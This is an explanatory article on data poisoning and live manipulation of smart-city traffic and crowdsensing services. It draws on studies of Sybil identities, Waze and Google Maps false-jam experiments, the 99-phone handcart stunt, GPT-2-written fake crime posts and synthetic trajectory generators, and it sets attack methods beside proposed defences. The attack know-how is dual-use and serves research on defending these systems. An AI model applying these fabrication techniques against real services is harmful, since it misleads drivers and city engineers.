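# Poisoning of smart-city learning systems through crowdsourced and crowdsensed data

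## How do readings from residents' phones and wearables reach a city's models?

Crowdsourcing means collecting data, reports or labels from an open group of people. Crowdsensing is a form of crowdsourcing in which a service collects sensor readings from phones, watches and other devices that members of the public own and carry. Raghu Ganti, Fan Ye and Hui Lei coined the term "mobile crowdsensing" in 2011. Drivers take part in crowdsensing when the phones on their dashboards send in their speed, but tapping a button to report a crash is crowdsourcing without sensing.

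Cities, and the companies that serve them, use both to estimate traffic, air quality, noise and how residents move about. Cost is a large part of the reason. In Scientific American's *Can Google Make Stoplights Smarter?*, Matheus Vervloet, a product manager at Google Research, argued that existing data on vehicle movements could be cheaper and more efficient than new networks of traffic sensors. The contributions go to a platform, a service that combines them and trains or feeds a model. But the platform does not control the phones and cannot inspect them, and anyone may contribute, including someone who wants the estimate to be wrong.

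Data is collected from residents in two ways. In participatory collection, a person acts, for instance by photographing a pothole or reporting a closed lane. In opportunistic collection, the device sends data automatically, sometimes without its owner's knowledge. According to Apple's *Location Services & Privacy*, for example, an iPhone in transit with Location Services on periodically sends Apple its GPS data, travel speed, direction and barometric pressure, partly to improve road-traffic information. Navigation apps fall between the two. The driver chooses to start turn-by-turn directions, and Google then collects the phone's location, details such as the route taken, and readings from sensors such as the barometer, according to its *How navigation data makes Maps better for everyone*.

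A person usually has to lie each time to produce a false participatory report, whereas a device or program can keep supplying false opportunistic readings unattended. "Contributor" here therefore means an account or device that submits data, which may not represent a separate person. One attacker may run many false contributors, called Sybil identities.

### From one phone to a traffic forecast

A phone on a dashboard works out its position from satellite signals, with help from nearby Wi-Fi hotspots and cell towers, and calculates its speed and direction from successive positions. False data can enter at this first step if someone transmits counterfeit satellite signals or if other software on the phone gives the app an invented position. A correct measurement can also be misleading. For example, a phone left in a parked car registers a speed of zero even when traffic on the street is moving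 at 50 km/h.

The app or the operating system then sends the reading to the platform. Apple describes its transmissions as anonymous and encrypted. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading or altering the message in transit, but it does not establish that the reading was true when the phone sent it. A program that imitates the app may also be able to send messages that do not come from a moving phone.

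On the server, the platform assigns each reading to a road segment and combines it with readings from other phones on that segment. In August 2009, Google told its users that each phone sends its speed, and that the combined speeds of "thousands of phones moving around a city" give a picture of live traffic. Search Engine Roundtable reproduced the statement in *Google Tracking Phones & Devices For Traffic Data* (2009). These positions and speeds are called probe data.

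Combining readings protects a busy road better than a quiet one. If a platform takes a plain average, and 40 honest phones report 50 km/h while two false contributors report 10 km/h, the estimate falls only to about 48 km/h. With only two honest phones, it falls to 30 km/h. A real platform is likely to filter and weight its readings, so this example shows the direction of the effect but not its size in practice.

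The platform now has a live speed for the segment, and it can judge congestion by comparing that speed with what is normal for the road at that hour. Google also adds data from partners such as local transport departments, and reports from Maps users about crashes and construction, so a person can submit a false incident report without using a sensor. The remaining work happens on the platform's own computers, where an outsider can't insert new readings without breaking in, but any false data already received is processed with the rest.

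One way Google uses aggregated phone data is to build a stored history of each road's typical traffic by time of day and day of the week. *Google Maps 101* (Lau, 2020) gives the example of the 280 freeway in Northern California, where traffic typically moves at 65 mph between 6 and 7 a.m. but at only 15 to 20 mph in the late afternoon.

In the last stage, Google uses machine learning to forecast traffic from live conditions and historical patterns, because drivers need to know what the road will be like half an hour ahead. *Traffic prediction with advanced Graph Neural Networks* (Lange and Perez, 2020) describes the design that Google and its sister laboratory DeepMind put into service. They grouped adjacent segments that share significant traffic into "Supersegments" and trained a graph neural network, a model that treats each segment as a node and links it to the segments that follow it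 or meet it at an intersection. Linked nodes exchange information, and the model predicts the travel time for the whole Supersegment.

The links let the model account for how a jam on a side street spills onto a larger road. It seems that a false jam on the side street could therefore also lengthen the forecast travel time for the larger road, though Lange and Perez did not test that.

How much a model relies on live readings or history depends on the trip. According to Google's description of the data behind its road-management product, the model relies largely on real-time data for short routes. For longer routes, it uses real-time data for nearby segments and relies on history for distant ones. It also relies on history for roads with few live signals. So false live readings should matter most near the time and place they are reported, while false historical data should matter most on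 distant stretches and lightly travelled roads.

### What else the public supplies

Traffic is the best-documented case, but cities can draw on several other kinds of public data:

- air quality, from small sensors that residents carry;
- noise, from phone microphones together with GPS positions;
- potholes, from the jolts that a phone's accelerometer registers in a moving car;
- physical activity, such as walking, running and cycling, from watches and fitness bands;
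- incidents, from people who report a crash, a closure or an object on the road.

Each type of reading reaches the city's models by much the same path, but the number of contributors varies. A main road may have hundreds of phones on it at once, while a noise or air reading may be the only one for its street that day.

### Traffic lights that follow the phones

Green Light, a Google Research project that began working with cities in the early 2020s, uses crowdsourced driving trends from Google Maps to advise city engineers on the timing of traffic signals. According to Google Research's *Green Light*, the system first infers how an intersection's lights currently run, including the cycle length and the share of green time for each direction. It then models how traffic stops and starts there and proposes a change, such as a few more seconds of green. The city's engineers accept or reject the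 proposal on a dashboard. If they accept, they can put it into effect in as little as five minutes with existing equipment, and Google measures the number of stops afterwards.

Google Research lists Green Light as "available in over 100 cities worldwide" and credits it with savings on up to 47 million car rides a month. Some of those cities may not be using it, since Daily Hive's *City of Vancouver partners with Google's Green Light AI program* (2026) put the number of participating cities at about 20 in the summer of 2026. Google's *AI for sustainability* reports recommendations for roughly 540 intersections by the end of 2025, about 420 of them added that year. That is still a small number by the standards of large cities, as Greater Manchester alone has 2,400 signals.

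Boston has used this advice to retime or coordinate over 10% of its signalized intersections, according to the City of Boston's *Project Green Light* page. The City of Boston's *Mayor Wu Announces Expansion of Project Green Light Signal Optimization Program* puts the count at 114 intersections in 20 neighbourhoods, and Google's *Our project to reduce traffic emissions with AI has expanded* (2025) dates that milestone to May 2025. The crowd data appear to have been good enough to improve the lights. The traffic-analytics company INRIX evaluated the pilot's second phase for the city and found an average 13.5% reduction in delay and 20% fewer unnecessary stops at the newly retimed intersections.

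Neither Google nor Boston reports any attempt to mislead the system. Human review also makes a quick attack unlikely to succeed, because a false jam lasting one afternoon would still have to show up in the driving trends and then convince an engineer. A distortion that lasted for weeks would be harder to notice. The City of Boston states that any driving trends Google shares with it are aggregated, anonymized and protected with differential privacy, a technique that adds noise to statistics to hide individuals. An engineer can use such figures to judge whether a proposal suits the intersection, but can hardly tell from them whether the data came from genuine phones.

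Some cities also have little data of their own to check the advice against. David Atkin of Transport for Greater Manchester praised Green Light for finding opportunities "where we previously had no visibility". Vancouver began a pilot on July 17, 2026. Daily Hive reported that the city keeps full control of its signals and will not give Google its existing timing plans, so Google will have to infer both the signal timings and the traffic there largely from the movement of phones.

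### Poisoning and live manipulation

Data poisoning is putting false or altered data into a training set so that the model learns something wrong. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks against ITS Applications with Provable Convergence*, apply the idea to transport models. They class the travel data that phone users share as crowdsourcing, and note that any malicious user, or anyone who hacks a user's device, can easily send poisoned data to the server.

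Their formal version is compact. Let x̄ be the honest training data, x the altered data, and S(x) the model that training produces from x. The attacker wants some particular wrong model, y*, and so looks for the x that makes

|S(x) − y*|

as small as possible, subject to ‖x − x̄‖ ≤ δ. The limit δ keeps the altered data close to the honest data, so that the change stays inconspicuous. Wang and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the training data and the model completely, which a resident with a phone does not. The formula is best read as a statement of what a poisoner is after, and of the worst case.

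Live manipulation does not change S(x). The attacker feeds false current readings to an already trained model or a plain average, and the output is wrong for as long as the false readings keep coming. The closest standard term is "evasion". *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses it for attacks that mislead an already trained model with crafted inputs. Live manipulation is a broader term because false readings can also distort a traffic map that uses no learned model.

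On the map, either one can look like an accidental fault. The cases in this table are hypothetical and all concern the same 50 km/h street.

| Cause | Traffic example | How long the error lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | An attacker submits slow trips at 8 a.m. every weekday for some weeks, and the next model trained on the record forecasts a rush hour that does not exist. | Beyond the end of the attack, until training on better data corrects it |
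| Live manipulation | False slow positions make the empty street look jammed this afternoon. | Until the false readings stop and drop out of the live estimate |
| Honest sensor error | Tall buildings disturb satellite reception, and a phone on a slow service road appears to be on the street beside it. | As long as reception there is poor |
| Uneven coverage | Few phones pass at night, so the platform relies on history and misses a real jam. | Until more phones pass |

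Training sets also contain honest errors and gaps, which can teach a model something wrong just as poisoned data can. Poisoning differs from these in being deliberate, but a speed reading contains no evidence of intent.

Live manipulation becomes poisoning when the platform stores false readings and trains on them. This can happen even if the attacker only wanted to distort the live map for one afternoon, because the same readings feed both the map and the historical record. But the platform may discard the false readings before storing them, or honest readings may outweigh them.

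False readings shift a forecast more when it draws on a shorter record. Lau reported that in 2020, after the pandemic had upset normal traffic, Google changed its models to favour patterns from the last two to four weeks over anything earlier. Suppose a forecast simply averaged the weekday mornings in its record, and an attacker made a street that normally runs at 50 km/h appear to run at 10 km/h on five of them. The learned speed would drop to 40 km/h if the record covered four weeks, or 20 mornings, but only to about 49 km/h if it covered a year, or about 260 mornings.

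The false week would also drop out of the short record sooner, as newer mornings replaced it. A median, which is the middle value rather than the average, would stay at 50 km/h in both cases. Lau does not give Google's weights, so the calculation illustrates a trade-off and does not estimate the company's exposure.

A wrong forecast can also affect later data. According to Lau, Google Maps looks for a lower-traffic alternative when it predicts heavy traffic. If a falsely reported jam sends real drivers elsewhere, fewer phones remain on the street to provide accurate readings that could correct the error. This consequence of the design is plausible but unmeasured.

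In federated learning, each device keeps its readings, trains a copy of the model on them, and sends only the resulting update to a server, which merges updates from many devices. Zhao and colleagues point out that a malicious participant can still inject poisoned data without direct access to the shared model.

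## Why is it hard to tell a fabricated contribution from a real one?

A speed reading reaches the platform as a short message with a number, a place, a time and usually some identifier. A fabricated reading can have the same fields and equally ordinary values. To reject it, the platform needs outside evidence, such as who sent it, what device produced it, or how fast traffic on that street was moving. A service open to everyone seldom has this evidence, and it may also be paying people to send more readings.

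### One party can hold many identities

Many defences compare contributors and trust the majority, which works only if the contributors are separate people. If 40 false contributors report 10 km/h on a busy road where 40 honest contributors report 50, the average falls to 30 km/h. With one more false report, even the median drops to 10.

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002), the standard account of why fake identities are hard to rule out, argues that one party can always present several identities unless a trusted authority vouches that each belongs to a different party. The only exceptions require conditions that no large system can meet in practice.

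A computer on a network can get information about a stranger only through messages. If no authority vouches for the stranger, the computer must either run its own test or rely on participants it has already accepted.

Two parties can directly prove that they are distinct only by doing something that one alone could not, such as solving two hard puzzles in the time one machine needs to solve one. But machines differ in power, so an attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest participant the system admits can pass as ρ participants (rounded down). For example, an attacker whose computer is 50 times as powerful as the weakest phone it admits can pose as 50 phones.

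Even this limit holds only if the system tests everyone at once. Otherwise the attacker can pass the test under one name, then reuse the same machine to pass it under any number of others. A traffic platform could hardly test all its phones at once, because they join whenever their owners set off.

Vouching doesn't solve the problem either. If the system accepts any newcomer that q existing participants vouch for, an attacker with q identities can use them to vouch for an unlimited number of others. And if the honest participants test newcomers at different times, an attacker with one ordinary machine can pass the tests of one group of q after another, gaining a new identity from each group. With 1,000 honest participants and q = 20, the attacker gets 50 identities.

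Douceur also showed that if a system can tolerate a fraction φ of false identities, and each attacker can hold g identities, the system can tolerate only a fraction φ/g of its participants being attackers. For example, a method that tolerates 20% false accounts can tolerate only about 2% dishonest people if each of them runs ten accounts.

Unlike the peer-to-peer networks Douceur wrote about, a crowdsensing platform has a central operator that could certify contributors. But *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that the certifier must ensure that each party gets exactly one identity, that Douceur offers no method for this, and that in practice someone has to do it manually or in person. A city that required passport checks for noise readings would probably lose most of its contributors.

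Services therefore use simpler substitutes, such as an email address or a number tied to the phone. Police Detector, an app whose users report speed cameras, derived its user IDs from an identifier on the phone. For *Characterizing Improper Input Validation Vulnerabilities of Mobile Crowdsourcing Services* (2021), Khan, Woszczyk and colleagues submitted 540 false camera reports from one account. The service accepted only 103, apparently because it limited reports per user. The researchers then created 86 fake users on an emulator, a program that imitates a phone, and the service accepted false cameras almost everywhere in the world.

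### The sender controls the app and the device

The simplest way to produce a false reading is to fool the sensor. *FIDC* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of holding a lighter near a phone to make the air seem hot. Shaking a fitness tracker to add steps would work the same way. The server may receive the same message as it would from altered software or a program that imitates the app.

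Khan and colleagues investigated how often services check such messages. Others had already misled Waze and Google Maps individually, and Khan's team wanted to know whether other services shared the weakness. They reviewed 3,295 apps, found 112 that relied on mobile crowdsourcing, and chose ten well-known ones from five fields: fitness, prices, transport, places and safety.

The team had no access to the services' computers. They fed the apps false sensor readings, automated input on the apps' screens, or sent the server forged messages. They raised numbers such as distance or speed step by step until the service rejected them. They then used another request or a second account to check whether the service had stored the false value or shown it to other users.

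Eight of the ten services accepted false data.

| Service | What users report | A false input that the service accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Strava | Runs, rides and swims | A 50,000 km run completed in 3.5 hours |
| Fitbit | Walks, hikes and runs | A single activity of 1,609 km |
| Map My Run | Runs | A run about four times the circumference of the Earth |
| Basket Savings | Grocery prices | Milk at $8 instead of $3.49 |
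| ToiFi | Public toilets | Toilets in the middle of the ocean |
| Police Detector | Speed cameras, accidents, roadworks | Cameras far from any road |
| Transit | Their position while riding a bus | A bus travelling at 2,350 km/h |
| Neighbors by Ring | Crimes and other local incidents | Crime reports written by a language model |

Six of these services together accepted about 7,400 imitation messages. Three-quarters of the messages went to ToiFi and Police Detector, where the researchers worked across a grid of the whole globe, so the total mostly reflects how many values they tried. The total also measures only acceptance, which is a weaker result than changing what other people see.

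The clearest evidence that fabricated data affects other users comes from transit apps, which are also closest to a city's own concerns because they predict bus arrivals. On a rural route at a quiet hour, Khan and colleagues made an emulated phone appear to ride along at 12 km/h, and a nonexistent bus appeared on two other phones running the app. Faking a much higher speed also changed the arrival time those phones displayed. In a further test at 20 randomly chosen speeds, the false bus appeared on the observing phone 17 times. At 2,350 km/h, the attack worked in only three of ten attempts.

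The study could not test the remaining two services, Google Maps and the fuel-price app GasBuddy, at scale because both used certificates that kept the researchers from reading and imitating the apps' messages. This does not show that the services were safe, but the certificates did make imitating the messages harder. A check that runs only on the phone gives much less protection. For example, Map My Run's app limited the duration of a run when displaying it, but the server stored any number it received.

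The study dates from 2021, and the services may have tightened their checks since. At the time, Fitbit replied that the report did not qualify for a reward because the company could find no security impact on its customers.

Short of hardware evidence that a device is genuine, a server can still refuse the impossible. Khan and colleagues recommend checking each input against what is known about the world:

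- A run should be no longer than the 350-mile record for non-stop running plus a 20% margin, which would remove 98.65% of the range that Strava accepted.
- A British bus should go no faster than the 70 mph limit plus 20%, or 84 mph.
- A speed camera should lie within 10 metres of a road. Only 3 of 2,701 points on the researchers' global grid would pass.
- A grocery price should be close to prices from another source.

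They would also label new accounts as new and link every accepted value to the account that sent it.

These percentages measure how much of the accepted range the checks remove, and an attacker doesn't need most of that range. The team's first bus, at 12 km/h, would pass the speed check, and a false camera placed beside a real road would also pass. But the checks need no change to anyone's phone, and they limit how far one report can shift an average. The researchers propose using them alongside majority votes and reputation scores, which seems right.

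### There is often no independent reading

The platform collects data from the public about a street because it lacks the ground truth, meaning the actual state of the world that the data should describe. If a road sensor measured traffic at 50 km/h, a phone's report of 10 km/h would be suspect, but a city with that sensor would have less need for the phone's data.

This problem is more serious when the facts change quickly. An inspector can visit a reported pothole the next morning, but nobody can measure at nine o'clock how fast traffic was moving at eight. Grocery prices are an intermediate case. Khan and colleagues note that they change infrequently, so a service could verify a new price before displaying it. A traffic map that waited for verification would show every real jam late.

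Without ground truth, the platform has to infer what is true from the contributions themselves. *Towards data poisoning attacks in crowd sensing systems* (Miao, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes a widely studied method called truth discovery, which estimates each contributor's reliability and gives the more reliable ones more weight. But the platform estimates both the truth and each contributor's reliability from the same data, which may be false. A majority vote needs several people to report on the same thing at about the same time, which may not happen on a quiet street.

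Agreement among contributors can also mislead. Zhou and colleagues consider a group of contributors who agree on a wrong value and scatter their reports around it in a normal distribution, the bell-shaped spread that honest measurement errors often have. If the group is large enough, their reports look like the consensus and make the honest ones look like outliers.

An outlier can also be true. The first driver to reach a new jam reports a speed that conflicts with the road's history and with data from phones that passed a minute earlier. That report is valuable because it is the first evidence of the jam, but an attacker trying to invent a jam would send the same thing. A stricter filter removes more false reports but makes the platform slower to detect real events.

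Honest mistakes also make fabricated reports harder to identify. Zhou and colleagues judge the location and the measurement in each report separately. If a phone uploads a noise reading late, the report may carry the wrong location even though the measurement was accurate, and they count such a reading as valid. Another contributor may stand in the right place and send an invented number. Checking the location would flag the late but accurate reading and miss the invented one.

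### Rewards attract false data

*Attack under disguise* (Miao, Li and colleagues, 2018) names sabotage and financial reward as reasons people poison crowdsourced data. Dividing the reward-seekers into the lazy and the selfish helps, because their data look different.

Zhou and colleagues cite reports of lazy participants who submitted random values to get paid without doing the work. These values aren't chosen to cause a particular error, but they can still do harm. Invented speeds spread evenly between 0 and 100 km/h average 50, so they don't shift the average on a street where traffic is moving at 50. On a street jammed at 10 km/h, equal numbers of random and honest reports would give an average of 30 and partly hide the jam.

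Selfish contributors want a larger reward than honest data would earn, or some other private gain, so their errors lean in the direction that benefits them. Zhou and colleagues imagine an estate agent who submits low noise readings for the area where he is selling homes. Hostile contributors aim only to make the estimate wrong. They will forgo payment, and they may submit honest data for weeks to earn a good reputation before they send anything false.

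Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2018) add in *Secure Mobile Crowdsensing with Deep Learning* that some users fake their reports to protect their privacy.

People can gain from fabricating exercise on fitness apps. Map My Run's "You VS the Year 2020" challenge made anyone who covered 1,020 km that year eligible for prizes from the clothing company Under Armour. That is less than 3 km a day, so a cheat could qualify with plausible runs that no limit on distance would catch. Khan and colleagues also note that health insurers increasingly use fitness data to set premiums, which gives customers a reason to inflate their activity. The team showed that the services would store fabricated exercise, but it entered no real challenges, deleted its false runs afterwards, and did not measure how many people fabricate exercise for gain.

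*Gaming the Game (2012)* describes two kinds of users who faked their locations on services that let people "check in" at shops and restaurants. "Monetary" cheaters wanted the discounts that some venues offered for repeated visits, while "gamer" cheaters wanted virtual rewards. Apps that gave other apps false GPS coordinates were already available for iPhone and Android. A false check-in at the café next door was harder to detect than one across town, because the false distance was smaller than the normal error of the phone's positioning. The services also used check-ins to recommend places to other users, so people who cheated only to get a reward could distort those recommendations too.

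Some wireless networks make larger and more regular payments. Helium, for example, is a network of privately owned hotspots, which *Proof of Backhaul (2022)* puts in the hundreds of thousands. Owners earn tokens for providing coverage, and according to *Techno-Economic Assessment in Communications (2023)*, they submit cryptographic proofs that a hotspot was serving a particular place at a particular time. Because payment depends on location, owners have a reason to misstate it. *Trust or Bust (2025)*, a survey of threats to networks of this type, includes a case study in which providers could more than triple their profits by cheating, with minimal effort. The case study did not measure how many providers cheat.

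An obvious remedy is to pay for accuracy instead of volume. Xiao and colleagues describe a scheme in which the server adjusts its payments based on the quality of each user's reports and learns by trial and error which payments discourage faking. In a simulation with 60 users, the share of faked reports fell to 10% after 2,000 rounds. But the simulated server could judge report quality with an error rate of only 10%. A real platform without ground truth would first have to find a way to judge quality that accurately.

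Rewards matter more for tasks that pay per report than for traffic speeds, which phones send in the background. A city that offers vouchers for noise readings should expect people to invent some of the readings.

### Software can generate plausible data

Fabricated posts are harder to catch when they resemble real ones. Neighbors by Ring, an app for sharing reports of local crime, rejected all 100 posts that Khan and colleagues assembled from random dictionary words, but accepted 23 of 100 written by GPT-2, a language model from 2019. After the researchers trained GPT-2 further on 1,080 genuine posts, the app accepted 66 of 100, and 80 when the posts included a relevant picture. A program designed to recognise GPT-2's writing helped little, since only 55% of the posts it flagged were fake and it found only 53% of the fakes. Language models have improved greatly since then, so an attacker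 today would probably get more posts past the same filter, though Ring may have changed it.

A trip is harder to fake than a short post because it has to follow roads, take a believable amount of time and differ from the other fake trips. *Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy Protocols for Trajectory Data (2025)* notes that a platform can easily detect fake users who send too many identical trajectories, and presents an attack that generates varied trajectories limited to points a traveller could reach.

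*TrajFlow* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that can generate varied trips on a national scale. Its training data were millions of trips that phone apps recorded across Japan in 2023. A user specifies a departure time, a mode of transport, and start and end zones, and the model fills in the route.

It uses a technique called flow matching. During training, the program takes a real trip x₁ and some random noise x₀ and mixes them in a proportion t between 0 and 1:

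xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + t x₁

The model takes the mixture as input and learns to predict x₁ − x₀, the direction from the noise to the real trip. To make a new trip, it starts from fresh noise and takes about ten steps, each in the direction it predicts.

For each trip their model generated, Li and colleagues found the most similar real trip, matched the two routes up as closely as possible, and measured the widest remaining gap between them. Nationwide, the median gap was 0.19 km, compared with 5.3 km for DiffTraj, an earlier generator. The new model also reproduced the differences in typical trip length between modes of transport in Tokyo.

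Li and colleagues built the model to protect privacy and to spare researchers the cost of real location data, which are difficult to obtain and share. They suggest using it for urban planning, traffic management and disaster response. They did not test it as a means of attack, but it is reasonable to infer that someone could use it to give false contributors believable trips. The code is public, although the Japanese data are not. Nasser, Alagha and colleagues (2025) have already used generative models against crowdsensing. In *Poisoning Behavioral-based Worker Selection in Mobile Crowdsensing using Generative Adversarial Networks*, they poison the process by which a platform chooses its contributors.

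Realistic trips may not be enough to fool a detector. The distance measure rewards similarity to real trips, so a program that copied them would score perfectly. A good score therefore does not show that a detector would be fooled. An attacker also needs the trips to mislead the platform. Trips that match normal traffic in every respect will not make the platform report a jam, and the more the attacker slows them down, the less normal they become. Kocian, Girolami and colleagues (2024) found something similar when they injected false data into maps of where people move. The average value of the attacker's data determined the chance of detection, and their filter removed the injected data with high precision.

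The Japanese model also doesn't link trips to individual people. Li and colleagues used no lasting user identifiers, so the trips it generates aren't connected by a home, a workplace or a weekly routine. A platform that followed each account for a month might notice that a false contributor never slept in the same place twice, but it would also have to record where every honest contributor slept.

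## What have false reports done to real traffic services?

A few researchers and one artist have made Waze or Google Maps show traffic jams that did not exist, and in two of the experiments Waze then recommended a different route. They did this on campus roads, rural roads and quiet streets, which the researchers chose to avoid misdirecting real drivers. Only simulations show what the same false data might do to traffic across a city.

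### A jam on a university campus

Waze is a navigation app that estimates congestion from its users' positions and speeds and lets them report accidents, hazards and police. Ben Sinai, Partush and colleagues created a false jam in the app on the campus of the Technion, a university in Haifa, Israel, and described it in *Exploiting Social Navigation* (2014). This is probably the student demonstration that *Digital Eyes on the Road* (Tavori, Turkcan and colleagues) dates to March 2014, since both accounts involve emulated Android phones on campus roads.

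The team ran the real Waze app on emulated phones and fed it fake GPS positions. Opening accounts was easy because Waze asked for an email address but did not verify it.

Early attempts to create a false jam on Waze failed. Stationary false drivers produced no jam, regardless of their number or arrangement. Ben Sinai and colleagues suspect that Waze classified them as people who had opened the app but not yet set off. Slow-moving false drivers didn't work either, apparently because traffic on the campus is always slow. A jam appeared only when the false drivers travelled faster than usual for a while and then slowed down. The team concluded that Waze compares the current speed on a road with earlier speeds there.

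Fifteen false drivers were then enough to make Waze mark the road as congested at 8 km/h. Waze changed its recommended route from a 1.5 km route that took three minutes to a 1.6 km route that took four. The jam stayed on the map for about 20 minutes after the false drivers stopped. The researchers had varied the drivers' timing and movements to make them look human, but the attack still worked when they repeated it without this disguise.

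A false hazard report had less effect. It appeared at once on nearby users' maps, but Waze did not route anyone around it. Even when a user reported a "traffic jam", Waze only displayed a notice. The team did not try false road closures because it considered them too risky for real users.

Ben Sinai and colleagues claim that an attacker could "completely determine" the route Waze plans for someone. One detour that added a minute on one campus is weak evidence for this claim. They also did not measure whether any real driver took the longer route.

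### Empty roads and virtual cars

Gang Wang, Bolun Wang and colleagues (2016) tested Waze more systematically in *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services*. (This is a different group from the Wang and colleagues whose formula for data poisoning appears earlier.) Their university's ethics board approved the experiments. They chose roads in thinly populated areas, worked mostly between 3 and 5 a.m., and scanned continuously for other Waze users. They stopped if one came near, which happened twice in the congestion tests.

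When no other Waze users were nearby, a single slow virtual car always made Waze show a jam, on three roads in Texas and on 18 others in five US states and British Columbia. The speed below which Waze showed congestion depended on the type of road: 40 mph on a highway with a 65 mph limit, 20 mph on a local road with a 45 mph limit, and 15 mph on a residential street with a 25 mph limit.

The team then showed that a false jam could change a route. Waze had recommended the targeted road to the researchers' own test user as the fastest way, but after the attack it switched that user to a detour. Waze rerouted only when its estimated travel time was shorter for the detour than for the congested road, so a false jam should divert few drivers from a road that has no good alternative.

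On most city streets, an attacker would also have to outweigh honest drivers. Wang and colleagues imitated this contest by sending a slow group and a fast group of virtual cars past the same point together. The speed that Waze displayed was not a plain average, because it gave extra weight to the larger group. They inferred this rule:

S = (v × M + a × m) / (M + m)

M is the number of cars in the larger group, v is their speed, m is the number of cars in the smaller group, and a is the plain average speed of all the cars. The table applies the rule to a street where honest phones report 50 km/h and false ones report 10 km/h.

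| Honest phones | False phones | Plain average (km/h) | Rule inferred for Waze (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2 | 48.1 | 49.9 |
| 3 | 2 | 34.0 | 43.6 |
| 2 | 3 | 26.0 | 16.4 |
| 1 | 99 | 10.4 | 10.0 |

The rule protects a road better than a plain average while most phones there are honest, and worse once they are not. An attacker on a quiet street can therefore gain a great deal by adding the one false phone that ends the honest majority. Wang and colleagues worked out the rule from outside the service, using two groups that each moved at a single speed, and Waze may have changed its method since.

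A false jam lasted 25 to 30 minutes if nobody else drove by. Once the combined speed returned to normal, Waze removed the jam within two to five minutes. But in a 50-minute test, three slow virtual cars kept a jam on the map even though two fast ones passed at the same intervals.

*Ghost Riders*, the later journal version of the study, also reports a test of scale. One laptop could run only about ten emulated phones, so the researchers wrote lightweight programs that imitated the app's messages and ran 1,000 virtual cars from a single server. On a secluded Texas highway at night, these cars made Waze show a jam after five minutes, and it lasted for the rest of the hour-long test. Waze did not stop them, although all 1,000 used the same internet address. One car would have been enough on an empty road, so the test shows that an attacker can easily create many identities, but not that 1,000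 of them could overcome honest traffic in a city.

Google Maps also showed false accidents, construction and objects on the road about two minutes after the researchers entered them in Waze, but it did not show the false jams. Waze removed a false event after two consecutive "not there" responses from users, so this check depends on people driving past and responding.

Wang and colleagues reported their findings to Google and Waze, and they say this led to significant improvements in Waze's security and privacy. By the time of the journal version, new users had to confirm a phone number by text message. The team warned that attackers could get around this check with disposable numbers, and proposed a defence based on records showing that two phones had once been near each other.

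### Ninety-nine phones in a handcart

The Berlin artist Simon Weckert used real phones. At a May Day demonstration, he had noticed that Google Maps showed a huge traffic jam where there were only people on foot. Nobody had sent the service false data, but it had apparently classified the crowd's phones as slow traffic. Weckert wondered whether he could produce the same error without the crowd.

Weckert borrowed and rented 99 phones, each with its own SIM card and Google account, and put them in a red handcart. According to Android Authority's *One year, 99 phones* (2020), he spent more than a year preparing for a single day, with no trial run. His video, released in early February 2020, shows streets on Google Maps turning from green to red as the cart goes by, including outside a Google office. Tavori and colleagues write that the long red stretch took about an hour to appear. Raponi, Sciancalepore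 and colleagues (2020) date the walk to 1 February, but Weckert kept the real date secret to protect the accounts he used.

He told the newspaper *Frankfurter Allgemeine* that the jam appeared only under two conditions, according to Android Authority's *A guy carted 99 phones around to create traffic jams* (2020). The cart had to keep moving, because Maps showed no jam when the cart stood still. No other vehicle could pass at normal speed, because Maps then showed normal traffic again.

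Google has not explained either condition, so what follows is inference. The phones had to keep moving, which suggests that Maps ignored stationary ones, perhaps because they are usually in parked cars or nearby buildings. The stationary false drivers at the Technion had failed on Waze in the same way. Ignoring stationary phones probably does a service little harm, since traffic in most real jams creeps forward.

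The effect of the passing car all but rules out a plain average of phones. If 99 phones move at 4 km/h and one car at 50, the average is about 4.5 km/h, which is still a jam. The rule inferred for Waze would also have kept the road red. At least three other explanations fit:

- Maps may have treated phones that moved together as a single vehicle, as it would need to do for passengers on a bus.
- It may have given more weight to fast readings, because a car can't drive at 50 km/h through a real jam, while a slow phone may belong to a pedestrian.
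- It may have classed the cart's phones as doubtful and relied on them only when it had nothing better.

Weckert's account doesn't show which explanation is right. Under any of them, the empty street mattered more than the number of phones, and the cart would have failed on a road with ordinary traffic. If one fast reading can clear a false jam, one false fast reading might also hide a real jam, though Weckert did not try that.

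Google replied good-humouredly that it enjoyed creative uses of Maps because they helped to improve the service. It said it could tell cars from motorcycles in some regions, but could not yet identify wagons. Telling cars from motorcycles matters if fast readings count heavily, because a motorcycle riding between the lanes could make a real jam look like moving traffic. Google did not describe any filter against false contributors in its reply.

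The evidence is weaker than for the Waze experiments because it consists of a video and the artist's account, with no published measurements. Google did not dispute either, though, and Torrey Hoffman, an engineer on Google Maps, wrote that he believed the stunt was possible. Android Authority mentions that someone repeated it with as few as 20 phones, but gives no name, place or source.

### From Google Maps to a simulated city

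Cihan Eryonucu and Panos Papadimitratos, of the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, attacked Google Maps and described the attack in a 2022 paper, *Sybil-Based Attacks on Google Maps*. In *On the Impact of Sybil-based Attacks on Mobile Crowdsensing for Transportation*, Söderhäll, Alimadadi and Papadimitratos (2025) count this attack among the successful ones on live services. They write that emulated phones or scripts misled the traffic estimates, with no device physically in the target area. A year before the 2022 paper, Khan and colleagues had been unable to test Google Maps at scale because of its certificates, but the certificates were evidently not an absolute barrier.

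The 2022 attack may not have been aimed mainly at traffic data. *Detecting Mobile Crowdsensing Sybil Attackers via Presence Verification* (Eryonucu and Papadimitratos, 2024) describes it as falsely inflating the popularity of places. Phones supply data on both traffic and the popularity of places, so both descriptions may be right, but the attack is less clear evidence of false traffic than the experiments on Waze.

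None of the live tests measured how much time real drivers would lose. Söderhäll and colleagues could not ethically measure this on a live service, so they built a simple navigation service in SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator. They simulated 187,500 vehicles over 24 hours in a model of the German city of Ingolstadt, and half of them used the service. Each user reported its road and speed every second. The simulated server averaged the last five minutes of reports, updated the result every 30 seconds, and sent each user along the fastest route. It had no filter for false data and no trained model.

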